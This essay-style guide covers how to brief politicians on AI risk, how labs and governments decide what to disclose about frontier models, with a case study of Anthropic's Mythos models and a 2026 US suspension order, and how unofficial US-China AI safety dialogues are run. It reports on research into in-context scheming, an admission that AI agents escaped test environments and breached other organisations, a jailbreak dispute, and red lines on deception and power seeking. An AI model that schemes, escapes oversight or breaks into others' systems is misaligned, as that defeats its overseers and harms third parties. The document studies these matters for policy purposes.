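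The more serious problem is that the signatories said only that the risk deserved priority, not how likely it was or what governments should do. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed and went on building more powerful systems. A briefer who cites the signatories to argue for a ban is using their authority for a conclusion they did not endorse. The briefer can avoid this in one sentence by saying that the signatories disagree about the remedy and that some respected scientists reject the warning altogether.

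### The explanation and the evidence

Experts usually start their explanations at too advanced a level. García Martínez avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking", and explains how developers train AI before saying an AI system might deceive people. Many listeners assume that if a system misbehaves, an engineer must have programmed it to. Some think a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. The rest of the argument sounds like science fiction to these listeners until the briefer corrects those beliefs.

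She also gives listeners points they can repeat, because a politician who supports a campaign has to explain why to constituents and journalists. One of her lines is that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that it learns from large amounts of data instead of being written line by line like ordinary software, and its developers cannot fully explain how it works. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of her first post passed on similar advice from civil servants to make one key point, or two at most, and explain it as if to a 12-year-old.

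Short lines lose their qualifications when other people repeat them. "Grown, not built" is a fair description of training, but a minister might conclude from it that developers have no influence over how a system behaves, when they have a lot through the data they choose and the behaviour they reward. García Martínez has also quoted Amodei's remark that people understand maybe 3% of how AI systems work. That was one executive's guess on a podcast, but it sounds like a measurement when a politician repeats it in a debate. A briefer should choose lines that stay true without the explanation, and can test them by asking a staff member to explain the point back a day later. García Martínez tries new arguments on staff because they are more candid than their bosses about what they haven't understood.

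For evidence, she uses research, press articles, opinion polls and comparisons with other industries. One example is a 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues, *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*, which she presents with a two-minute video and an article from *The Times*. A briefer who uses the paper should add that it tests what models can do in situations the researchers set up, and cannot show how often models do it in ordinary use. Real incidents are stronger evidence, and several were available by late 2026.

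Polls may show an MP that a position is popular, but they are not evidence of whether AI is dangerous. García Martínez cites one that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 79% of respondents supported a UK AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

Her comparison with other industries is more substantial. Engineers must show that a bridge will hold before the public uses it, and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it, so she argues that AI developers should have to meet a similar standard. The comparison is weakest on proof, because engineers know how to calculate what a bridge will carry, but nobody has an agreed way to prove that a very capable AI system is safe. A rule that demanded such proof could therefore amount to a ban. ControlAI would welcome a ban, but a listener who thinks he is agreeing to safety tests should be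 told that the rule could have this effect. The comparison can also use up the meeting if the conversation stays on bridges.

### Objections

García Martínez answers five common objections in her accounts and forum comments. Her answers help keep a conversation going, but most would need more work for a listener with expert advisers.

| Objection | Her answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
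| Technology bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Independent scientists give the same warning, and some employees gave up millions of dollars in equity to speak out | Sincere people can still be wrong |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Boards do not always prevent harm | Whether regulators, courts or insurers would |
| ChatGPT is barely good enough for recipes | Real examples show that AI can behave in worrying ways | How soon such behaviour could do serious damage |
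| Governments could not control social media, so they cannot control AI | Nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act earlier | Why regulation would work better this time |
| China will build it anyway | A race to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable | What would persuade China to hold back |

The answer on China is the weakest because it is a hope without a plan. A backbencher may accept it, but a prime minister would ask what Beijing had agreed to and how anyone would check.

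Vague objections are harder to deal with than hostile ones. When a listener says only "that won't happen", García Martínez asks questions until she finds the belief behind it. The objection about company boards came from a parliamentarian who had just heard about the risks and saw no need for the government to act. If a listener raises no objections, the briefer should worry, since the listener may just be waiting politely for the briefing to end.

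### The request for action

One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then she has mentioned possible next steps much earlier. This seems right for a campaigner, because the listener will guess that a request is coming and can judge the explanation better knowing what it is for. Mentioning next steps early also keeps a large and distant problem from seeming hopeless.

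The request has to be something the listener can do. A backbench MP can sign a statement, ask a minister a question, speak in a debate or propose an amendment. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had drafted it with ControlAI's help. He later introduced a full bill that ControlAI had written. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, however (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

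A briefer who makes a small first request with a larger one in mind should state the larger one at the first meeting. Otherwise, supporters may feel tricked when a newspaper describes them as backing it. ControlAI's statement, for example, calls for binding regulation, while the organisation wants a prohibition. García Martínez says that conversations moved on to a prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Some supporters have publicly called for one, but signing the statement does not imply support for a ban.

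Briefers also need to decide beforehand what they will give up. García Martínez gives the example of carbon pricing, where a campaigner who would accept either a tax or a trading scheme should not lose the policy by insisting on one. In AI, a campaigner might compromise on which body enforces a rule but insist that the rule be binding.

She insisted on using the word "extinction". Staff and MPs told her early on that nobody would sign a statement containing it, but she thought a milder word would misstate what the scientists had said. More than 100 parliamentarians eventually signed. About half of those ControlAI briefed did not, and nobody can know how many of them the word put off without trying a milder text.

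### The next contact

Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so their praise is weak evidence that it went well. García Martínez looks instead for actions that require some commitment, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament. She also notices when the listener writes something down, because that often shows which point mattered to them. At the end she asks who else might be interested.

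She also takes notes, but once took them so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy, perhaps because the remark was not meant for wider use. Writing down a few key words and filling in the rest afterwards is safer. The terms the two sides agreed determine what the briefer may pass on.

The follow-up should contain whatever the briefer promised, one next step and a date. García Martínez gave just over 150 parliamentary briefings, of which only about ten were follow-up sessions, so her accounts are much better evidence about first meetings than about what keeps a politician working on the subject a year later.

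### Advice and advocacy

An adviser is supposed to help a minister decide, while a campaigner wants the minister to do a particular thing. The adviser has done the job properly even if the minister then chooses something the adviser would not have chosen. Both owe the minister the truth, and García Martínez calls honesty an obligation. But a campaigner can leave the opposing case to opponents, whereas the minister may never hear it if an adviser leaves it out.

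Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), independent advisers must respect the government's right to decide and recognise that science is only part of the evidence. They may publish their advice even when it seems to contradict policy, subject to normal confidentiality. The government should publicly explain its reasons when it decides against their advice, but campaigners cannot expect this.

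The principles do not cover government-employed scientists, who work under other codes. This matters for AISI, whose staff brief ministers as officials and are less free than an outside professor to disagree in public.

Informing a minister can include disagreeing with them. The UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, updated in March 2025, gives each department's chief scientist the job of challenging ministers directly. The government's overall chief scientific adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet without waiting to be asked. Such an adviser can tell a minister that a plan rests on a false claim about what AI can do, but the minister decides whether a danger justifies slower economic growth.

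Researchers from outside government often mix the two roles. In July 2026, Oxford academics told MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, a research finding with an obvious policy message, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The remedy in the 2010 principles is to make clear in what capacity one is speaking. A scientist can set out the evidence first, then say that what follows is a personal view about policy.

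### Uncertainty and dissent

García Martínez advises briefers to say how certain they are and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. She thinks politicians trust this more than confidence, because people who want something from them always sound confident. This is good advice, but the listener also needs to know where experts disagree. Under the government's guidance for chief scientists, policymakers should draw on a wide range of experts, particularly when there is uncertainty.

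Intelligence analysts in the UK express likelihood more exactly. Under the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they choose from a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities, such as "unlikely" for roughly 25–35% and "likely" for roughly 55–75%. They separately rate their confidence in the evidence behind the judgement as high, moderate or low. The government warns them against phrases such as "Y might happen", which hint at a judgement without making one. Briefings on AI often use such phrases, for example when they tell a minister that AI "could" escape human control without saying how likely that is.

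A briefer could use this method without claiming to be as precise. He might say with high confidence that AI systems have deceived people in tests, and with low confidence that a future system would escape control, because the evidence is indirect and the technology changes quickly. Low confidence does not mean the danger is small. He would also need to say separately how bad the outcome would be, because on the analysts' scale a 5% chance of catastrophe is a "remote chance", yet few leaders would ignore it.

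The briefer should then give the best opposing argument, in words its supporters would accept, and say what evidence would change his own mind. This takes a minute or two and protects the briefer, because a minister who first hears of the dissent from someone else will wonder what else he left out.

### Briefing a head of government

ControlAI says that it has briefed the British prime minister's office and given it a draft bill (ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*). A meeting with the prime minister's staff does not show how a prime minister would respond, so most of García Martínez's methods remain untested at that level.

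Some of the advice for briefing backbenchers should also apply to leaders. Any busy person benefits from plain language and one or two memorable points, and a leader's past promises are even easier to research than a backbencher's. Naming a decision early matters more with a leader, because a leader can make it. Rehearsing with staff also matters more, since a leader's advisers will check the visitor's claims.

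Cold outreach that works with backbenchers probably does not work with ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one for ControlAI. ControlAI mostly targeted backbenchers, so the count does not show that its campaign failed, but its success with them led to few meetings with ministers. A public statement is also the wrong thing to request from a prime minister, because signing it would commit the government, whereas an MP who signs is expressing an opinion.

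A list of famous names will probably impress a leader less than it impresses a backbencher, because most backbenchers have nobody to ask whether Hinton is right, while a prime minister can ask AISI, the intelligence agencies or Hinton himself. An exaggeration that nobody in an MP's office would notice may reach an official who knows the subject better than the visitor does.

A leader may have only 15 minutes, a third of the time García Martínez usually had. It makes sense to start with the decision the leader faces, describe one real incident, and say how likely worse ones are and who disagrees. That leaves time to set out two or three options and their drawbacks, including those of doing nothing, with at least five minutes for questions. A campaigner can recommend one of the options, while a government scientist would normally only describe them. The briefer should ask before leaving which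 official will follow up, and send that person a one-page note the same day.

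## Deciding what to disclose and on what terms

Participants should agree on the terms of a conversation before anyone says anything sensitive, because a speaker who asks for confidentiality afterwards is relying on the listener's goodwill.

### The terms available

| Terms | What the listener may do | Who can check it later | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the record | Quote it and name the speaker | Anyone | There is nothing to leak, but the speaker has to defend it |
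| Unattributed | Use it with a vague description of the speaker, such as "a senior official" | The listener, and others only if they find a second source | The speaker may suffer at work and will probably stop talking |
| Chatham House Rule | Use the content without identifying the speaker or anyone else present | The people who were in the room | Organisers may stop inviting whoever broke the rule |
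| Non-disclosure agreement | Only what the contract allows | Both parties, and a court if they end up in one | The injured party can sue |
| Classified | Discuss it with people who have the right clearance and need to know | Cleared officials and some oversight bodies | The person who leaked it may face prosecution |

The Chatham House Rule protects less than people often expect. It lets participants repeat what was said but not who said it, and in a field with about five leading companies, a remark about an unreleased model may reveal the speaker's company. Anyone who wants the content kept private needs a confidential briefing or a contract. Organisers of unofficial talks between rival states often add their own rules.

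A contract cannot release a British government department from its duties under freedom of information law, although the law exempts some information that outsiders supply in confidence. Lobbying registers may also reveal that a meeting took place.

A lab should think carefully before inviting a government to classify what it shares, because the lab may then be unable to discuss its own model's weaknesses with the engineers who could fix them. Many of those engineers are foreign nationals without clearance.

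### Two dangers in sharing information

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has studied what experts from rival countries can safely tell one another. Its paper on unofficial US-Chinese talks, *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), concentrates on two dangers.

They call the first "proliferation", meaning the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities, such as writing sophisticated code, can be used for both helpful and harmful purposes. Safety research can cause proliferation too. In one common method, people rate a system's answers and developers train it to give more of the answers people prefer. This makes the system both easier to control and more useful, so a rival who learns to use the method better may build a stronger system as well as a safer one.

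The second danger is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which others learn how advanced a country's AI is when its government wanted to keep that private. Developers have similar worries about their own secrets. A participant may reveal such information on purpose to build trust, or let it slip while discussing something else, such as where companies are investing. A rival could then prepare countermeasures or attack a weakness the disclosure revealed. It might also act more boldly because it no longer has to guess what the other side can do.

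Governments sometimes reveal their capabilities deliberately, and Guest and Williams point to historical cases where this made relations more stable. They are unsure whether leaks would speed up an AI race. Learning the truth might lead a country to relax if it had overestimated its rival, or to hurry if it had underestimated it. Formal models of such races also give conflicting results, so the national security objection is better supported than the concern about racing.

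### Topics that are safer to discuss with a rival

Guest and Williams group the safer topics under seven themes. They chose topics that people can discuss usefully from public information, or where sharing technical knowledge would do little to make a rival's systems more capable.

| Theme | What participants can discuss | Why it is safer | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Risk assessments, outside audits, safety frameworks | Needs no private technical detail, and some practices, such as better security, reduce proliferation | How an audit works on a particular model, which may reveal its design or training data |
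| National regulation | Lessons from existing laws, such as whether to have one regulator or several | Concerns institutions and law | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased systems |
| International rules | New institutions, and "red lines" that no developer should cross | Needs no private information about models | Experiments on unreleased systems |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | Norms on what researchers publish, joint institutions, ways to share AI's benefits | Understanding a publication norm does not help anyone evade it | How a lab protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
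| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Published research and possible routes to accidents or misuse | Adds little to what a rival can already read | New problems seen in private models |
| Technical safety methods | Safe interaction between AI systems, limiting their pursuit of power, detecting abnormal behaviour | Does little to make a system more capable | Techniques that also make a system more useful, and details of the systems they were tried on |
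| Safety tests | Auditors' access and independence, and tests of whether a system could evade human control | A rival would struggle to use an uncontrollable system as a weapon | Tests of offensive abilities, because testers often have to bring the ability out first |

Even the safer topics can reveal information through emphasis. If one delegation talks mostly about cyber attacks, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first has seen a new cyber capability. News that a lab has just begun testing for a particular danger can have the same effect. A delegation can reduce this problem by working from an agenda of published papers and giving each risk as much time as it would have given it a year earlier.

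The reasoning about evasion tests is the most outdated. Guest and Williams thought in 2024 that a rival could hardly use an AI's ability to escape oversight as a weapon. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic has since admitted that its agents got out of test environments and breached other organisations. An agent that can break out of a test environment can probably break into somebody else's network, so detailed methods for testing escape now look more like knowledge that could help an attacker. It is still safe to discuss who should run such tests and how independent the testers should be.

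### How Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared large-scale AI-driven cyber attacks that year. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software first, through Project Glasswing. The project's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

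Anthropic mostly briefed governments before giving them access to the model. It had briefed senior officials across the US government by the time Defense One published its April article. According to the news site NCT, Reuters reported on 16 April that the White House was preparing to give federal agencies access. Australian agencies reportedly received a briefing but no access in the weeks after the announcement. Information Age reported that Anthropic later let the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, use the model.

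In June, Anthropic brought in more partners, choosing organisations whose code was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The public learned that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a few in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash machines remotely, and another was a chain of bugs that gave an attacker full control of a Linux system. Developers have since patched both, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders could examine those examples but largely had to trust Anthropic about the total.

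Giving the model first to the companies that own the code made sense, because they can write the patches. The drawback is that a private company decided which organisations, and therefore which countries, could protect themselves first.

### The June suspension and the allies

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with extra safeguards for general use. It reserved the less restricted version, Mythos 5, for approved users. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its other models stayed available, so the order did not apply to Mythos Preview.

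In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Reuters saw a copy, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. Others doubted that the power applied, because customers use AI models remotely and export rules do not control remote access.

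Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which other companies' models could also do. It added that the US government and Britain's AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch.

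The government may have learned of the problem from Amazon. According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found weaknesses in the model, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with US officials before the order. If they are right, a private warning from one company led the government to act against another company's product, and customers around the world lost access without seeing the evidence.

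Allied governments found out how much they depended on Washington's decisions. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that the order cut off about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia. The organisations had been using Mythos 5 to check systems such as power, water and healthcare. Washington also refused Britain an exemption. At the G7 summit in Évian that week, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off access overnight.

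The allies asked for a way around the ban. Several delegations discussed access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to three unnamed diplomats cited in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The partners could have been countries or companies. The summit ended without an agreement.

On 26 June, Lutnick approved some trusted partners, all of them American. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* cites a source who told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, while Mint's *Trump administration rolls back part of Anthropic model ban* puts the number in the dozens. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, so allied users waited 18 days, four more than the chosen American ones.

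The gap was short, but the settlement had longer effects. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. The US government would now usually know about a new Anthropic model before any ally did.

### Confidential testing and compulsory requests

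AISI tests models in confidence under voluntary agreements with their developers, often before release, and publishes some of what it finds. For example, it published a blog post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. The arrangement lets independent specialists examine a model the public cannot use, and gives outsiders a second opinion on the developer's claims. But readers of a summary cannot repeat AISI's tests or tell what it left out.

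The agreements also depend on the companies and, increasingly, on the US government. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access.

Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which draws on Politico, quotes a senior US official calling this the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

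The Financial Times reported in August that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks held around the King's summit with executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the access would last, he said that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

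Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a legal power that AISI lacks, to enforce requests for documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. A company that refuses, or sends incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. Its staff have to protect trade secrets, so the answers it compels companies to give do not become public.

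The Commission can insist on an answer from a lab, but its power is strongest once a model is on the European market, and by then European customers may already be using it. If a lab offers a model only to American organisations, the Commission may have little to enforce, even though an early warning would be most useful at that stage. AISI is more likely to see a dangerous model early, as long as the company and Washington agree.

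### A worked example

Suppose an American lab discovers that its unreleased model can find serious flaws in software that banks and hospitals use. The lab has reported hundreds of these flaws, but the software's developers have patched only a few. The lab might sort what it knows as follows.

| Information | Its own government | An allied minister | A rival's experts | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
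| The model's general ability | Early, with test results | In confidence, before the announcement | At the announcement | Once key defenders have had time to prepare |
| Unpatched flaws | To the agency that defends the affected systems | Only those that threaten the country, through its cyber agency | Nothing | A total, without details |
| Patched flaws | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
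| How the lab got the model to find flaws | To official testers | To the country's testing institute, if US law allows | Nothing | An outline |
| Ways around the safeguards | To official testers, in writing | To the testing institute, if US law allows | Nothing | That weaknesses exist and how to report more |
| Use of the model | For defence | For defence, if US law allows | None | Later, with safeguards |

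The lab should tell the software's maintainers about a flaw before it tells any government, or at least at the same time. An intelligence agency may be tempted to keep a flaw unpatched for its own operations. One person familiar with the thinking of several US agencies told Defense One that the agencies wanted secure code but also to use AI to find network vulnerabilities. If the maintainers already have the report, no agency can quietly prevent a patch.

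An allied minister needs to know which services are in danger, how soon patches will arrive and which official should call the lab. The technical details should go to the minister's cyber agency. Before demonstrating the model, the lab should ask its lawyers whether US export rules require a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note on the June order, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

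The rival's hospitals probably run some of the same software as American ones, so its experts have a good reason to discuss defence. The two sides can discuss how long maintainers need to write patches and how a lab should decide when a model is safe to release. The American side should not reveal which products its model is best at finding flaws in, because an attacker would then know where to look.

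The public announcement will also alert rivals and criminals to what is now possible, which is a reason to give defenders a head start. The lab can still make its claims partly checkable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each bug report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and releasing the report itself after the patch. Anyone can then confirm that the lab had the finding when it claimed to. If the model does damage before any of this happens, incident-reporting rules apply instead.

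### Weighing secrecy against scrutiny

Secrecy is easiest to defend for an unpatched flaw, because publishing it gives attackers instructions. There is also a good case for confidential testing, because a lab will let outsiders look harder for weaknesses if competitors can't immediately read the results. Confidentiality also lets an official admit that a hospital network is badly protected without criminals learning which one.

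The same protection makes it easy to exaggerate or be wrong. In June, officials relied on evidence that Anthropic said it had received only verbally, and Anthropic based its reply partly on a report the public had not seen. More than 120 specialists signed an open letter against the order, according to Clubic, but most outsiders could not test either side's account. A government that shuts down a product should at least give the company its evidence in writing and let an independent tester examine it.

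As a partial remedy, Anthropic has proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that a government could explain how serious one was without publishing the method. But the companies would be grading failures in their own products, so the scale would need outside testers to be credible.

Unequal access is harder to fix. A lab that chooses partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do will favour the makers of globally popular software. A small country whose tax office depends on a local program would probably lose out, even though an attack on that program could stop its government from collecting revenue. The country may also install patches for the popular products late because nobody told it which were urgent. A lab can reduce the risk of late patching, without sharing its model, by giving every country's cyber agency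 the same list of urgent patches on the day they come out.

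## Running unofficial talks between experts from rival states

Nobody at a Track 2 meeting can commit a government, so the meeting can't produce an agreement between states. The participants can only work out an idea together and take it home to people with authority. In 2023, Guest and colleagues wrote a guide to organising such talks on AI safety, mainly for meetings that include Americans and Chinese. They had few AI dialogues to learn from, so they drew on Cold War scientists' meetings, a 1975 conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, and handbooks by mediators who had mostly worked on violent conflicts. They acknowledge that their own experience of AI safety dialogues is limited. The reasons they give for their advice are usually convincing, but several of the best-known dialogues have been run differently.

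### The main series

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security had run for seven years by 2026. Its two teams of security and technology experts held their ninth meeting in Munich in February 2024. By that spring, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they had reached shared understandings that AI-enabled weapons should obey the laws of war and stay under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

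Computer scientists from China, the US and Canada lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists discuss mainly extreme risks and publish signed statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) summarises the two statements from 2024.

- Oxford, 2023: the scientists called for global action on AI safety.
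- Beijing, March 2024: they proposed five "red lines" for AI systems, covering autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception.
- Venice, September 2024: they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for coordinated national oversight and worldwide funding of safety research.
- Shanghai, July 2025: they addressed the risk of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

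The Venice text came closest to setting out a policy. Under its proposals, developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing, and countries could make compliance with global standards a condition of access to their markets (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*).

A more military group met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official US-China talks on AI. The Americans included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the organiser. Participants in this series of talks had already worked on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In Thailand the American side hoped to finalise proposed standards for testing military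 AI, and planned to discuss AI's links to chemical and biological weapons afterwards.

Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times revealed in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics* reports that governments knew about the talks, and that participants said the meetings let both sides discuss the risks and encourage investment in safety research. The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates in conflict regions, led the meetings (Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*).

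Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted eight unofficial (Track 1.5 and Track 2) dialogues on AI between China and the West from 2022 to spring 2024, and only two of them focused on frontier safety.

### Aim and scope

Guest and colleagues recommend limiting the talks to a narrow subject, since participants who try to cover every harm from AI will discuss each one superficially. They chose catastrophic accidents caused by loss of control over AI. Such accidents threaten everyone, so participants can work on them without arguing about which country gains.

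That choice suits scientists better than it suits Chinese regulators. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that the regulators still worry mainly about information security and politically sensitive content. It predicts that they will give little support to proposals about loss of control, but may be more receptive to proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. Chinese scientists have signed IDAIS statements about loss of control, so the subject can be discussed in China. But an organiser who wants to influence a ministry within a year should probably start with talks about cyber attacks or biological weapons.

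The guide also advises organisers to treat the meeting as joint research and avoid anything that resembles a negotiation. They can put technical questions on the agenda, because these are more likely to have a right answer, and ask participants at the start which goals they share. This is good advice for a first meeting, but a group that never drafts anything may not find out where its members disagree. The Thailand group avoided this problem by working on texts, though nobody present could commit either army to them.

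### Money

Guest and colleagues want the talks to be funded by foundations without strong links to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish view of any participating country. People may refuse to attend a meeting they consider biased, and governments may ignore its conclusions. One Cold War series of talks lost credibility in the United States partly because Americans thought a major donor favoured communism.

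Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. An organiser should tell participants who is paying before they accept an invitation. The guide warns that facilitators lose trust when participants discover their motives late, and the same is surely true of donors.

### Choosing the participants

A good participant wants to solve the problem, follows the rules of the meeting and can look beyond the official position. The guide also recommends choosing people with good connections to the organisations the talks are meant to influence. Participants should know that some of the others have little influence over their own organisations. Otherwise they may feel deceived when another participant agrees with them and that person's company then does the opposite.

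Guest and colleagues favor inviting mostly people with a technical background in AI, but Xu and Sun found that such people are scarce in Track 2 dialogues on AI. The Geneva meetings included scientists from Western AI labs, but ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. Without engineers who build the systems, a group can agree on a safeguard that nobody knows how to implement. Inviting these engineers is awkward, though, because they are also the people most able to reveal how their employers build AI.

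The guide supports inviting Chinese participants despite their closer ties to their government, but notes that these ties may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also supports dialogue, but argues that the Communist Party's aim of using AI to build national strength seriously constrains Chinese scientists and companies. Both are probably right, though the same ties also help messages reach Beijing. An American participant should treat a Chinese colleague's agreement as a sign of what the Chinese system may tolerate, and check whether the colleague later writes the same thing under his own name.

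Guest and colleagues generally favour including people from other countries, even when the organiser cares mainly about the US and China. A wider group makes the talks look less like a contest between two powers. It also makes agreement harder and can favour the US side, because the ten leading countries in AI research are the US, China, India and seven clear US allies. Inviting people from neutral countries corrects this imbalance, but fewer of them may have the right expertise.

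### Publishing names and changing the group

Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule for what people say, but they are undecided about publishing the list of attendees. Keeping the list secret protects participants from political attack, so more of them will come, and it stops one controversial guest from discrediting the rest. Publicity can give participants credit for working on safety, which may attract others and make officials take them more seriously. As a compromise, Guest and colleagues suggest naming only the people who benefit from publicity and saying openly that others attended. They see no point in trying to hide the list from governments.

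Whether to name participants depends on what the talks produce. IDAIS has to name them because its statements depend on their reputations. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, as a signatory of the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements. A group discussing weapons accidents gains less from famous names. Either way, participants should expect the list to become public, since the Geneva meetings became public within about three months of the second session.

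Organisers of a series also have to decide how many people to replace between rounds. New participants create more relationships and can bring expertise the group lacks, but returning participants know the rules and trust one another more. The guide leaves the balance to the organiser. Keeping a stable core and adding a few new specialists each time seems safest, especially for a group that moves from autonomous weapons to biology, as the Thailand group planned to do.

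### Place, language and the glossary

The venue should be easy to get to and get visas for, and comfortable enough that people arrive at sessions rested. It should also offer meals and excursions, where participants often get to know one another. Guest and colleagues suggest neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, where neither side is the host and people may speak more freely. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams describe their venues as neutral countries, although one of them, Munich, is in Germany, a US ally. IDAIS has instead alternated between Europe and China, with two meetings in each.

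Many Chinese AI experts speak good English, but an organiser who insists on English will exclude some valuable people. Interpreters slow the conversation down, and they need to understand machine learning as well as both languages. Even a correct translation can mislead, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI notes that the Communist Party's official English text of July 2024 used "safety" where some earlier documents had "security".

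Shanahan's group found that the Americans and the Chinese had been misunderstanding each other because they defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. The Americans said "system" where the Chinese said something that translated as "platform". The two sides understood the difference only once both had written their definitions down.

Guest and colleagues recommend making a glossary, partly because the work builds cooperation. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams began with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set each government's published definitions side by side without trying to write shared ones. This method is better for rivals because a compromise definition could hide a disagreement until a crisis exposes it.

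### Running the sessions

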